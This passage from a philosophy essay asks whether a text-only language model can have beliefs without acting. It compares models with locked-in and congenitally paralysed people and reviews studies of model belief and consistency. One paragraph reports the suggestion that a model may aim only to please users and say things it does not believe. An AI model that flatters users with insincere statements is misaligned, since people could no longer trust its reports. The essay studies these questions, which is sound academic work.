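*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review, describes a study that avoided this problem with an eye tracker. Children with type 1 of the disease, and healthy children of the same age and sex, used their gaze to match pairs of items. The children's performance on the task was related to their social functioning. The review finds the wider evidence contradictory. For example, a 2002 study led by von Gontard reported normal abilities, while others raised concerns. Some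 studies used tests that required movement or had time limits, which could make a physically weak child seem less able than she was. One protocol excluded children with severe motor impairment, whose results would have been the most informative about whether thought needs movement.

Shapiro, in *Children with SMA should be monitored for cognitive function*, summarises more recent results from Ngawa and colleagues' study of treated children with type 1 SMA. Those who began treatment after their symptoms appeared were more likely to have below-average cognitive, communication and motor skills than those who began earlier. Their cognitive difficulties seemed greatest after about a year, and then steadily decreased.

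The children who had lost more movement also had more difficulty thinking, which someone could take as evidence that movement builds the mind. But they had probably also had more trouble breathing and spent more time in hospital, and they couldn't easily start a game or a conversation. The disease itself might also affect the brain. Any of these could slow a child's development, and the results don't show which did. A delay also doesn't mean that a child has no beliefs. A child who looks from one picture to the one that matches it believes the two are alike, even if she learned to do this later than other children.

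### Arms that someone has never had

Adults born without arms can give much more detailed answers than toddlers. Studying them also tests motor simulation theories, according to which people understand others' actions by silently imitating them in their own motor systems. On these theories, if a woman sees a man reach for a cup, her brain prepares a similar reach, which helps her recognise what he is doing and predict what he will do next.

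Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported a test of these theories in 2016. They compared a few people born with no upper limbs, or very short ones, with people who had typical arms. The eight experiments included tasks such as recognising arm movements, predicting how they would continue and remembering them. The people born without typical arms varied somewhat in their performance, but they could do these tasks as efficiently as the others.

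When people watch a moving arm, they tend to see it slightly ahead of its real position, unless the next position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that viewers were simulating the movement with their own motor systems. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza also found it in people born without arms, who had presumably learned what arms can do by watching other people.

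The participants born without arms could still move their legs, trunks, heads and eyes, and many people born without arms become very skilled with their feet. A defender of motor simulation could suggest that they understood a reach by simulating it with a foot. This would explain why they recognised that someone was trying to get a cup, but it explains less convincingly why they were sensitive to the particular positions that are awkward for an elbow or wrist. The experiments are strong evidence that a person can understand an action without having performed it. They also make it easier to believe that someone paralysed from birth could understand what reaching is.

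Together with the studies of speech and space, this is evidence against any theory that ties each kind of thought to its own kind of movement. People have learned language without speaking, spatial relations without crawling and arm movements without arms. But these cases don't show that someone could do without all movement. Lenneberg's boy could use his hands, the children with SMA could use their voices, and the adults without arms could use their feet. They may have learned from those movements what other people learn from speaking, crawling or moving their arms.

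### Someone who has never moved at all

Researchers could settle the matter by finding someone who has been unable to move any muscle voluntarily since birth, including her eye muscles, but has developed a mind that others can recognise. These studies include no such person. Researchers test children by watching where they reach, what they say or where they look, so every child they test has some means of acting. Most babies also kick before birth, so a strict test of the past-action requirement would have to rule out those movements or show that the child learned nothing from them.

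Some published messages are attributed to people with very severe disabilities who are said to have understood everything for years. Many of these messages come from facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the two of them pick out letters on a keyboard or board. Messages produced this way should not count as evidence here. In the early 1990s, researchers tested the method by showing the helper and the disabled person different pictures, without letting either know what the other had seen. The pair typed the name of the picture the helper had seen. Most helpers were sincere and did not know that they were choosing the letters.

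In 2009 many newspapers reported the case of Rom Houben, a Belgian man whom doctors had long considered unconscious. He appeared to describe his years of isolation by typing with a helper who held his hand. The neurologist Steven Laureys later arranged a test in which Houben was given information while the helper was out of the room, and the messages typed afterwards did not include it. A brain scan had suggested that Houben was conscious, so he may well have had beliefs of his own, but the typed messages were not evidence of what he believed.

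Tavalaro's conversations are different because she controlled her own eyes, even if a visitor could misread a glance. The man with ALS controlled the tone with his own nerve cells, and the computer recorded what he did. For someone paralysed from birth, researchers would need a method that was equally free of a helper's influence and didn't assume any experience of movement. Asking her to imagine playing tennis would be a poor choice, because she might not know what swinging a racket feels like. Naci's film experiment would suit her better. If her brain responded to the boy and his loaded revolver as other viewers' brains do, that would be some evidence that she had followed a story about things she had never been able to touch.

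## Whether producing text is a way of acting

The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had locked-in syndrome, dictated a memoir called *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking. The You On AI Field Guide calls it the most famous testament to the condition. Most of its readers never met him, and they know what he believed only from the words he chose. A text-only model also produces words and nothing else, which suggests an argument:

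1. Bauby's text is enough to show his readers that he had beliefs.
2. A language model can produce text that is just as coherent and well informed.
3. So the model's text is enough to show that it has beliefs.

Bauby's readers, however, rely on more than his text. They also know that it came from a man who could see his room and remember his life. The messages that newspapers attributed to Rom Houben made sense too, but once a test suggested that his helper was choosing the letters, the same words were no longer evidence of his beliefs.

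Bauby's beliefs also came from more than text. A locked-in patient can watch a nurse close the curtains, while whatever a text-only model has in place of beliefs about curtains came from text that other people wrote.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) examines bibliotechnism, a view that would explain the difference. On this view a language model is a cultural technology, like a library, and its text has meaning only because human authors meant something by theirs. When a model writes that the sea is salty, it passes on what people learned by tasting seawater. Models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these can get their meaning from the original human-written text. Newly invented names are harder to explain. A model can apparently make up a name for something it has just described and keep using the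 name to refer to that thing, although no human author gave the name a meaning. The comparison with libraries therefore weakens the argument from Bauby's book, but it may not cover everything that models write.

Bauby's case helps more with whether producing text is a way of acting than with what text is evidence of. He clearly acted when he blinked to choose a letter. So did the man with ALS who spelled with a tone, although he moved no muscles. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which is about consciousness, treats patients who communicate through a brain scanner as a less clear case, because they don't physically interact with the world they share with the clinician. But a patient who imagines tennis to say "yes" does so for a reason, and that seems to be what matters.

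AI researchers' use of the word "agent" doesn't settle whether models also write for reasons. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that they call anything an agent if it can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. This definition includes thermostats, and the environment may consist entirely of text.

### Whether text offers enough to do

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein explain why a model needs dispositions to act, as well as internal representations, to have beliefs. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, also require an internal state that represents what the system believes and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. A model could therefore represent the world in great detail and still have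 no beliefs, if its behaviour were too disorganised.

Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the worry that text is a poor means of performing complex actions. The first is that engineers have connected some models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. The first reply doesn't apply to text-only models, but the second does. They point out that people now do a great deal in text, and they see no reason why a human being who could act only through text should lack beliefs and desires.

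This is close to the argument from Bauby's book, and the imagined person has a body and a past that the model lacks. But Goldstein and Levinstein need the example only to show that an agent can do enough different things with text, and it works well for that because a woman who can only type can still apologise to her sister, cancel a loan or cheat at chess.

Goldstein and Levinstein then look for signs that models use this range of options to pursue goals. Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play games that economists use to study cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. The older version tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder. GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after it had made proposals.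 Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory in dealing with other agents. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that had only learned how people write about such games might show the same shifts without trying to win anything.

Coding agents, models connected to tools such as editors and web browsers, provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code, test it and try something else when the test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein list some complications. A user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may have given the model a patchwork of tendencies that depend on how someone words a request. The first two seem less serious than the third, because Roughley's office cleaners also have a goal that someone else gave them, and a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs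 during the day.

A text-only model has no tools, but it could write the same commands for a person to carry out. If it counted as a believer only when engineers connected it to an editor, whether it had beliefs would depend on the equipment around it, which was already hard to accept about the man with ALS. A connected model does have one advantage, since it receives the results of running its code, while a text-only model receives them only if the user reports them.

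According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the most serious problem is instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can lead to a very different answer. If a patient spelled out to her sister that the window was open, and to the nurse that it was shut, both would begin to doubt that she had a view about it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation with a model may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. If the second suggestion is right, a model's words reveal less about its beliefs, which makes those beliefs harder to discover in a system that produces only words.

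Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive. They want to know how stable a model's plans are when the prompt changes. They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

### Many beliefs and one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives a more definite answer. He deliberately adopts a theory generous to machines, Daniel Dennett's view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we need to attribute to it in order to predict what it does.

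Frankish tried this out on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, by asking about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it answered that he wasn't. He also asked where Sally should go if Balzac was her favourite author and she wanted to see where he had married, and the answer was Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without supposing that the model believed Balzac had married there. On another trial it answered that the wedding was in Paris. This kind of instability worries Goldstein and Levinstein, but Frankish still credits such models with millions of beliefs.

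Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. On Dennett's view, we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People have to stay alive and get on with one another, so it makes sense that they want to warn and persuade each other. A language model has no needs, and Frankish sees no way it would benefit from informing anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, which makes sensible moves without enjoying the game or wanting to beat anyone. The simplest interpretation is that the computer wants only to play chess.

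Frankish describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He thinks they have many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to give a reply that would count as cooperative in human conversation, meaning one that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed that Balzac had married there and that saying so was a good move in the game. It wasn't telling Frankish anything, because it had no wish to.

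Frankish therefore thinks producing text is acting, though models do only one kind of thing by producing it. On a definition like Stalnaker's, that may be enough for belief, since a system with even one desire can have beliefs that guide how it tries to satisfy that desire.

If we had only the text, we could interpret Bauby's book as a long turn in the chat game too. Frankish's answer is that what people say fits into a vast web of other things they do. A man who says he is thirsty, for example, also goes to the tap. This answer needs some adjustment for locked-in patients, who do almost nothing but communicate. Most of them once had such a web, but someone who was paralysed from birth and learned to spell with her eyes never had much of one. She would still have needs. If her eye was dry and she asked for gel, the gel would relieve her even if nobody ever mentioned it again. Her needs seem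 to explain better than the web why her requests are more than moves in a game.

Frankish considers the objection that a model which only plays with sentences should have beliefs only about sentences. On this view, ChatGPT may believe only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" makes for good replies, not that Balzac married there. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same behaviour, in which case his theory would treat them as equivalent. For a patient they are different. If she believes that the window is open, she expects to feel cold, but she could know that "the window is open" was the right thing to spell without expecting to feel cold. A text-only model never feels a draught, so its behaviour may not show whether its beliefs are about Balzac or about the word "Balzac", and a theory based only on behaviour provides no other way to tell.

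### Starting from the answer

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite conclusion about desire. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with human beings, with knowledge, beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories, whereas Cappelen and Dever start from what anyone can observe, for instance that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then infer what else must be true of ChatGPT from assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. Answering a question, for example, seems to involve knowing what was asked and wanting to reply.

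If ChatGPT really answers questions, it already acts, whether or not text is a good enough substitute for bodily movement. The dispute is therefore about whether "it answered my question" is an observation or just a convenient way of talking.

Cappelen and Dever think that many people dismiss the observation for bad reasons. One is that a language model is just a program for predicting text. They compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill isn't valuable because it is just dyed linen and cotton. The bill is made of linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is nothing more. Another bad reason is that models make strange mistakes. Children also give irrelevant answers and invent things, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. This is a good reply to the objection about errors, but it doesn't address the objection about instability, which is that no single belief fits a model's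 different answers.

The argument also depends on how reliable such observations are. Tavalaro's nurses looked at her every day and saw a "vegetable", and people who watched Houben's hand on the keyboard saw a man telling his story. Both groups were sure, and they made opposite mistakes. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to think that people judge chatbots better than they judged these patients, especially since developers trained the chatbots on human conversation. Researchers have begun to test models more directly.

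### Paris and New York inside the network

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for belief-like states inside models and asked whether they influence what the models write. In one example, they told a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asked it what the capital is. The model reasons in writing and gives a final answer. The researchers count this answer as an action, and the representations of Paris and New York that arise inside the network while it writes as beliefs.

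To find these representations, they copied the network's internal activity at one moment and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of a word in a neutral sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the model then wrote about Paris, they concluded that the copied activity represented Paris. They repeated this across many moments and layers of the network. The "belief dominance" of Paris is roughly the share of these checks that produced Paris. Subtracting the figure for New York gives a score that is positive when Paris, the original answer, dominates and negative when New York, the suggested answer, does.

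They tested Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on 300 factual questions that the models could answer correctly when nobody misled them. These were the median scores:

| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
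| The wrong answer, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| An instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| An instruction to treat the user as the authority | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave more weight to an encyclopaedia than to Reddit, and Llama was harder to sway. The results were similar but weaker in a second task, where the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen."

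It would have counted against belief if the scores had ignored the quality of the source, if they had been unrelated to the final answer, or if the internal states had accompanied the answer without helping to cause it. To test the last possibility, the researchers took a state that represented the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the network's activity while the model reasoned. The model then leaned more towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Any shift towards that answer counted, however small, so these figures don't mean that the model changed its answer that often.

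This is good evidence that the internal states affect what the models write, but weaker evidence that the states are beliefs. In both models, the wrong answer was strongest when the prompt told them to treat the user as the authority. A person given that instruction might well write "New York" but would still believe that the capital was Paris. The score may therefore reflect the answer a model is about to give more than what it believes.

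Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a similar worry about research that reads beliefs off a network's internal activity. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A nurse who doubts that a patient can hear may still talk to him as if he could. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current methods for reading internal states are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, and that researchers need to observe a model in many kinds of conversation. They count the moves a model makes in conversation as its behaviour.

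Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models could report their own scores. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high and showed each model 30 examples without explaining what the labels meant. Gemma labelled new cases correctly 39 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Llama reached 46 to 54 per cent on the factual questions but did hardly better than guessing on the pronouns. The researchers took their test from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but they decline to conclude that either model is conscious. They say their findings concern how the models process information, not experience.

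### One number behind sixteen answers

Instability requires a different kind of test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran one without looking inside the models. Like Ramsey, they treat a degree of belief as something that should show in many different choices. They asked nine models about three subjects: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment would go. Each subject had 500 cases, with 16 questions per case: one asked for a probability, two for a judgement on a five-point scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision.

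Twelve of the decisions came in matching groups of three. In the first version of one problem, a model had to say yes if the probability of an event was above a third. In the second, wrongly saying no was twice as bad as wrongly saying yes. The third offered a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. If the probability is p, the bet's expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above a third. Anyone with a settled view of the probability who cared only about the average result would therefore give the same answer to all three.

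Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind a model's answers to each case there is a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assume that

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers a and b depend on the question, and b is always positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers had nothing in common, no single number could have done this.

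Smolin and Wilder's predictions worked well for the most capable models. When they compared pairs of cases in which one of these models had answered differently, the predictions put the two in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The predictions remained accurate for these models when the researchers changed the subject or the way of posing the problem. Just asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and they were often more reluctant to say yes when the question described the choice as a bet.

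This largely answers the complaint about instability, at least for the best models and simple decisions. It also partly supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation may have its own beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason about a case several times before asking for a probability, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. But answers from different conversations still helped predict one another.

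Passing this test doesn't make something a believer, though. A simple risk calculator could work out one number for each patient and use it to answer all sixteen questions. It would pass perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient's kidneys. Failing wouldn't rule out belief either, since people also give different answers when someone rephrases a question. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim only that belief is a useful idea for predicting what the most capable models will do.

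### Whether the model needs the paralysed patients

If producing text is a way of acting, a text-only model differs from a Weather Watcher because it acts whenever someone writes to it. A theory that defines belief as readiness to act then gives no reason to deny that the model has beliefs. People who think it has beliefs don't need to show that a thinker could believe without being able to act, but they still have to show that its answers come from stable beliefs, and that these beliefs are about Balzac and kidneys as well as about words.

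If producing text isn't a way of acting, the model doesn't act at all. Anyone who thinks it has beliefs must then reject every theory on which belief requires readiness to act, and their argument depends on cases of believers who don't act. Paralysed adults won't be enough, because they once moved and would move again if they could. The argument would have to rely on imagined cases, the Weather Watchers and pure thinkers, whose possibility is much less certain.

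The experiments support counting text as action in the limited sense these theories need. What the best models write depends on their internal states and is coherent across many different questions. If only bodily movement counted as action, the man with ALS would have done nothing when he asked for soup. A critic could more plausibly say that he wanted the soup, while no such desire lies behind a model's words. But that objection is about the model's lack of desires, and giving the model a body would not answer it.

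## Whether the cases carry over to text-only models

Some people will still deny that a model acts when it writes, and conclude that it can't believe anything. The paralysed patients and the imagined thinkers suggest a reply:

1. Some thinkers believe things without acting.
2. So belief does not require action.
3. A text-only model does not act.
4. So its lack of action does not bar it from having beliefs.

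Paralysed adults give step 1 good support, but they all acted in the past. For thinkers who have never acted, the argument relies mainly on the Weather Watchers. So there is good evidence that belief doesn't require acting at the time, but much less certain evidence that belief doesn't require ever having acted, which is the version of step 2 needed for the model.

Step 2 also invites a mistake when several cases support it together, because a thinker might still have beliefs after losing any one of several features but not after losing all of them. The locked-in patient has lost movement but still has her past and her senses, while Swampman is ready to act but has no past. Even if both of them have beliefs, it doesn't follow that a thinker with neither movement nor a past could have any.

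Step 3 is false if writing is a way of acting. If it is true, the conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3. Even then, lack of action might be evidence against belief, because nearly everything that people think has beliefs also acts. That evidence is weak when something else explains the inactivity. Tavalaro's injury explained why she lay still, and a lack of limbs explains why a model doesn't fetch an umbrella. The cases differ, though, because her carers could find plenty of other evidence that she had a mind.

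### What each case keeps

The table compares what the thinker in each case has. The entries for imagined beings follow philosophers' descriptions of them, and the brain in a vat is a human brain that has always lived in a simulation.

| Case | Movement now | Movement in the past | Kind that acts | Sensory contact with the world | Experience | Thought without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
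| Locked-in adult | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completely locked-in adult | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though lasting goal-directed thought is disputed |
| Person who has never moved | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Weather Watcher | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pure thinker | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brain always in a vat | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
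| Text-only model | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Most of the model's entries are disputed because it has something that resembles the feature. It writes, it has a training history, and its training text comes from people who saw the things they wrote about. The last entry is "no" because a model computes nothing until someone runs it on text.

Every other thinker in the table has experience, even the pure thinker, which lacks nearly everything else. Someone who accepts Strawson's view that only beings with experience have beliefs can therefore agree that all these thinkers have beliefs and still deny that the model does.

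Whether a system thinks without being prompted seems less important. A woman whose illness put her into dreamless sleep whenever nobody was speaking to her would still believe between conversations that her name was Anna. An engineer could also keep a model writing all night by feeding its output back to it, and it would be odd if this alone gave beliefs to a model that had none.

### Looking into the pot

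Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines Alice asking which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob and a simple chatbot both answer Burundi. Bob could check by asking someone or consulting a book. The language model inside the chatbot produces "Burundi" because that word is likely to come next, which is also why it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. On his view, something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.

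In his 2024 clarification, Shanahan says he was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate, not making a claim about what models ultimately are. He thinks the word belongs in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot across the room is full of water, and another person goes over, looks in, and changes what she says and does. The bare model, which only turns a sequence of text into probabilities, is furthest from this, and Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. A chatbot is a little closer because it does something. Adding images, then tools, and then a real or virtual body makes the word steadily more appropriate.

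A completely locked-in patient can't go over to the pot either. But if she thinks it is full and then hears a spoon clang when a nurse drops it in, she will change her mind. She doesn't need to walk over as long as evidence from the pot can still correct her belief. A Weather Watcher can likewise correct its beliefs by observing the clouds.

Only text can correct a text-only model. It does respond to some corrections, and Gemma and Llama gave more weight to an encyclopaedia than to an anonymous post. People also learn most of what they know about Burundi from other people's words. But Alice can sometimes check a report against what it describes, whereas the model can only compare it with other reports. The cases of paralysed patients don't address this difference, because the patients can still perceive and the model can't.

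Shanahan's condition covers beliefs about the shared world, so it doesn't obviously exclude beliefs about arithmetic. He accepts that a model could reason without access to the world, since the validity of an inference doesn't depend on its subject. But he doubts that anyone can fully trust a model's conclusions without finding a mechanism inside it that follows logic, because it may be imitating the arguments in its training text. If researchers found such a mechanism, the model would have a good deal in common with Chalmers's arithmetician.

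### Taking the input to come from somewhere

Most people find it easier to credit a brain in a vat with thoughts than a chatbot, even though the brain has no ordinary contact with the things it thinks about. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) explain why they think this is right. On their account, a thinker needs sensorimotor representations that it treats as coming from outside, and it must try to explain them with a model of what is out there. It doesn't need causal contact with an external world. The vat brain meets these requirements when it sees steam and concludes that the kettle has boiled. Oved and colleagues say that language models don't meet them, because the models don't treat text as something that anyone meant, and those that receive images don't treat the images as having outside causes.

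This distinguishes the vat brain from the model without relying on where their inputs really come from. It also makes the question partly empirical. Oved and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models could describe a ball or a coconut but couldn't work out how a round object would affect the stability of a structure. That is evidence that those models understood physical objects poorly, but it doesn't show how they treated text.

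There is some reason to think that models treat text as having an author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a passage that begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believed this would probably believe. The paper describes writing as a process in which an author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which then leads to words. A model that infers the author's likely beliefs from the words is explaining its input by something outside itself, though it may not be aware of this.

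Even then, a text-only model would lack the sensorimotor representations that Oved and colleagues require. A pure thinker like the arithmetician lacks them too, so anyone who believes such a being is possible has a reason to drop that part of the requirement.

### Maps, traffic lights and storms

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to treating models as thinkers at all. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, who had proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge" and might build knowledge of the world from it. Goddu and colleagues argue that a map doesn't know the way home, although a person can use it to get there. They regard a language model as the same sort of tool, one that people use for their own tasks. They say it has no tasks of its own and, strictly speaking, doesn't do anything.

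A map knows nothing, but that can't be because people use it. An employer can use a clerk to add up figures, and the clerk still believes the totals are right. She differs from the map because she works out the totals and can use them to answer further questions. A language model also produces answers to new questions, so a critic who calls it a tool has to show that nothing behind those answers is a belief, rather than assume it.

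Goddu and colleagues' argument about causes is better. Suppose someone repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light appear in turn on a wall. She can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can provide an understanding of making something happen. They cite evidence that children develop this understanding from experience of their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

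If people can learn about causes from what others do, a girl who has never moved could learn about them by watching her father switch off a lamp. A text-only model can't watch anyone, but it receives many descriptions of people switching things off. Whether descriptions are enough is an open question. A Weather Watcher has less to learn from, since nobody on its planet does anything, and it might never understand what makes rain fall. It could still believe that rain was coming, just as the woman looking at the wall believes that green will be next. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a being that only predicts could have beliefs about causes, but not that it could have beliefs at all.

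Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating meaning* that prominent theories describe the brain as a generative model, which resembles generative AI in some ways. But an animal's brain must control the movements that keep the animal alive, so it has to predict how those movements will change what the animal senses. The animal can then test its predictions by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues think this is essential for genuine understanding to develop, and that generative AI, which learns passively, lacks it. *Shared worlds, shared minds* applies the point to perception, since an action, such as an eye movement, typically comes before each sensation.

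This is a claim about how understanding develops, so the exception would be a Weather Watcher, not a woman who becomes paralysed at fifty. Suppose that leaves on the Weather Watcher's planet curl before every storm. A child who wondered whether curling leaves cause storms could uncurl a few and see what happened, but a Weather Watcher can only wait for a day when the leaves curl and no storm comes. It can discover that it was wrong, but it can't choose the test that would show this soonest. Its understanding of storms would probably be worse as a result, and perhaps very poor. But a very poor understanding of storms doesn't stop people from believing that one is coming when the sky turns black.

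### Dismissals that go too fast

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine arguments meant to explain away the appearance of a mind in a language model. One common argument is that once we have described how the model works, we don't need to mention beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for instance, contrasts Sita, a woman whose answer to a question comes from her beliefs and her wish to answer sincerely, with a model that only works out one likely token after another.

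Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this description rules out beliefs only if it can't be true of something that has them. A neurologist could describe Sita's answer as the firing of nerve cells without showing that she had no beliefs. They add that "it predicts the next token" would fit any answer the model gave, so it doesn't help predict a particular one. Saying that the model believes Burundi is south of Rwanda does help, because the model should then also say that Rwanda is north of Burundi. This is a convincing reply to the argument from mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model has the belief. That depends on whether such predictions come true and on what explains them.

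The cases also give reason not to conclude too much from mistakes. A model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" may have received the word in three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The mistake would then be closer to a problem of perception than of arithmetic. Doctors have to make a similar allowance for a patient who fails a scanner test because she is poor at imagining movement.

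Other critics argue that belief or meaning requires something the model lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that such critics must establish both the requirement and the lack, and that scientists know too little about minds to be confident of many requirements. The curare experiment supports this caution, since Watson's theory was respectable but wrongly implied that Smith would stop thinking. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), for example, calls an AI system's model of the world "a representation without a practice" and holds that its significance depends entirely on the people who interpret it. Weather Watchers have no practices either, so on that view their representations of rain would seem to have no meaning of their own. Someone who thinks Weather Watchers are possible will want an argument that meaning requires a practice.

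Grzankowski and colleagues propose that if something seems to have a mind, people should assume that it does unless they find a reason not to. This default seems weaker for a language model than for a stranger, because a model trained on human writing would probably seem to have a mind whether or not it had one. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a similar point about consciousness, which is that training on human reports may fully explain a model's reports of its experiences.

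They think belief demands less. On a theory like the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right causes and effects. They allow that this theory of human belief may be incomplete, and call a state that fits it an "F-belief". If a model really has such a state, it doesn't matter that the model acquired it by imitating people. But the state still has to represent Burundi, and according to teleosemantics, whether it does depends on how the model acquired it.

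### Prediction as a history

A model has no ancestors that survived because they thought correctly. But defenders of teleosemantics usually allow selection by some process similar to evolution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the philosopher Nicholas Shea has relaxed many of the older theories' evolutionary commitments, which leaves more room for training to give a model's states their content. Whether training is similar enough to evolution may depend on which of its two phases is considered.

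In pre-training, the first phase, the model learns to predict other people's text, and its predictions don't affect what text comes next. Similarly, a Weather Watcher that expects sun and gets rain learns to expect rain next time, but its expectations don't affect the weather. Pre-training therefore can't satisfy the past-action requirement unless predicting counts as an action.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that even this history may connect some internal states with the world. They distinguish the immediate function of predicting tokens from further functions that a state may serve by helping with prediction. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways, so a model can work far more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising every description. Training therefore tends to favour states that track situations.

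Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's. When they altered the activity so that it encoded an opponent's piece as the player's own, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. The model was therefore using this encoding, and training had preserved it because it helped predict moves.

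This use matters because internal states can match the world by accident, as the ant's line matched Churchill's face. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a correspondence isn't enough by itself, but that text-based models may turn out to represent real things once we are clear about the role the correspondence has to play. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce states like those in the Othello model only in limited areas, because the game has fixed rules and only a few kinds of fact to track, whereas ordinary text is messy. They also say they aren't claiming that models know or understand anything.

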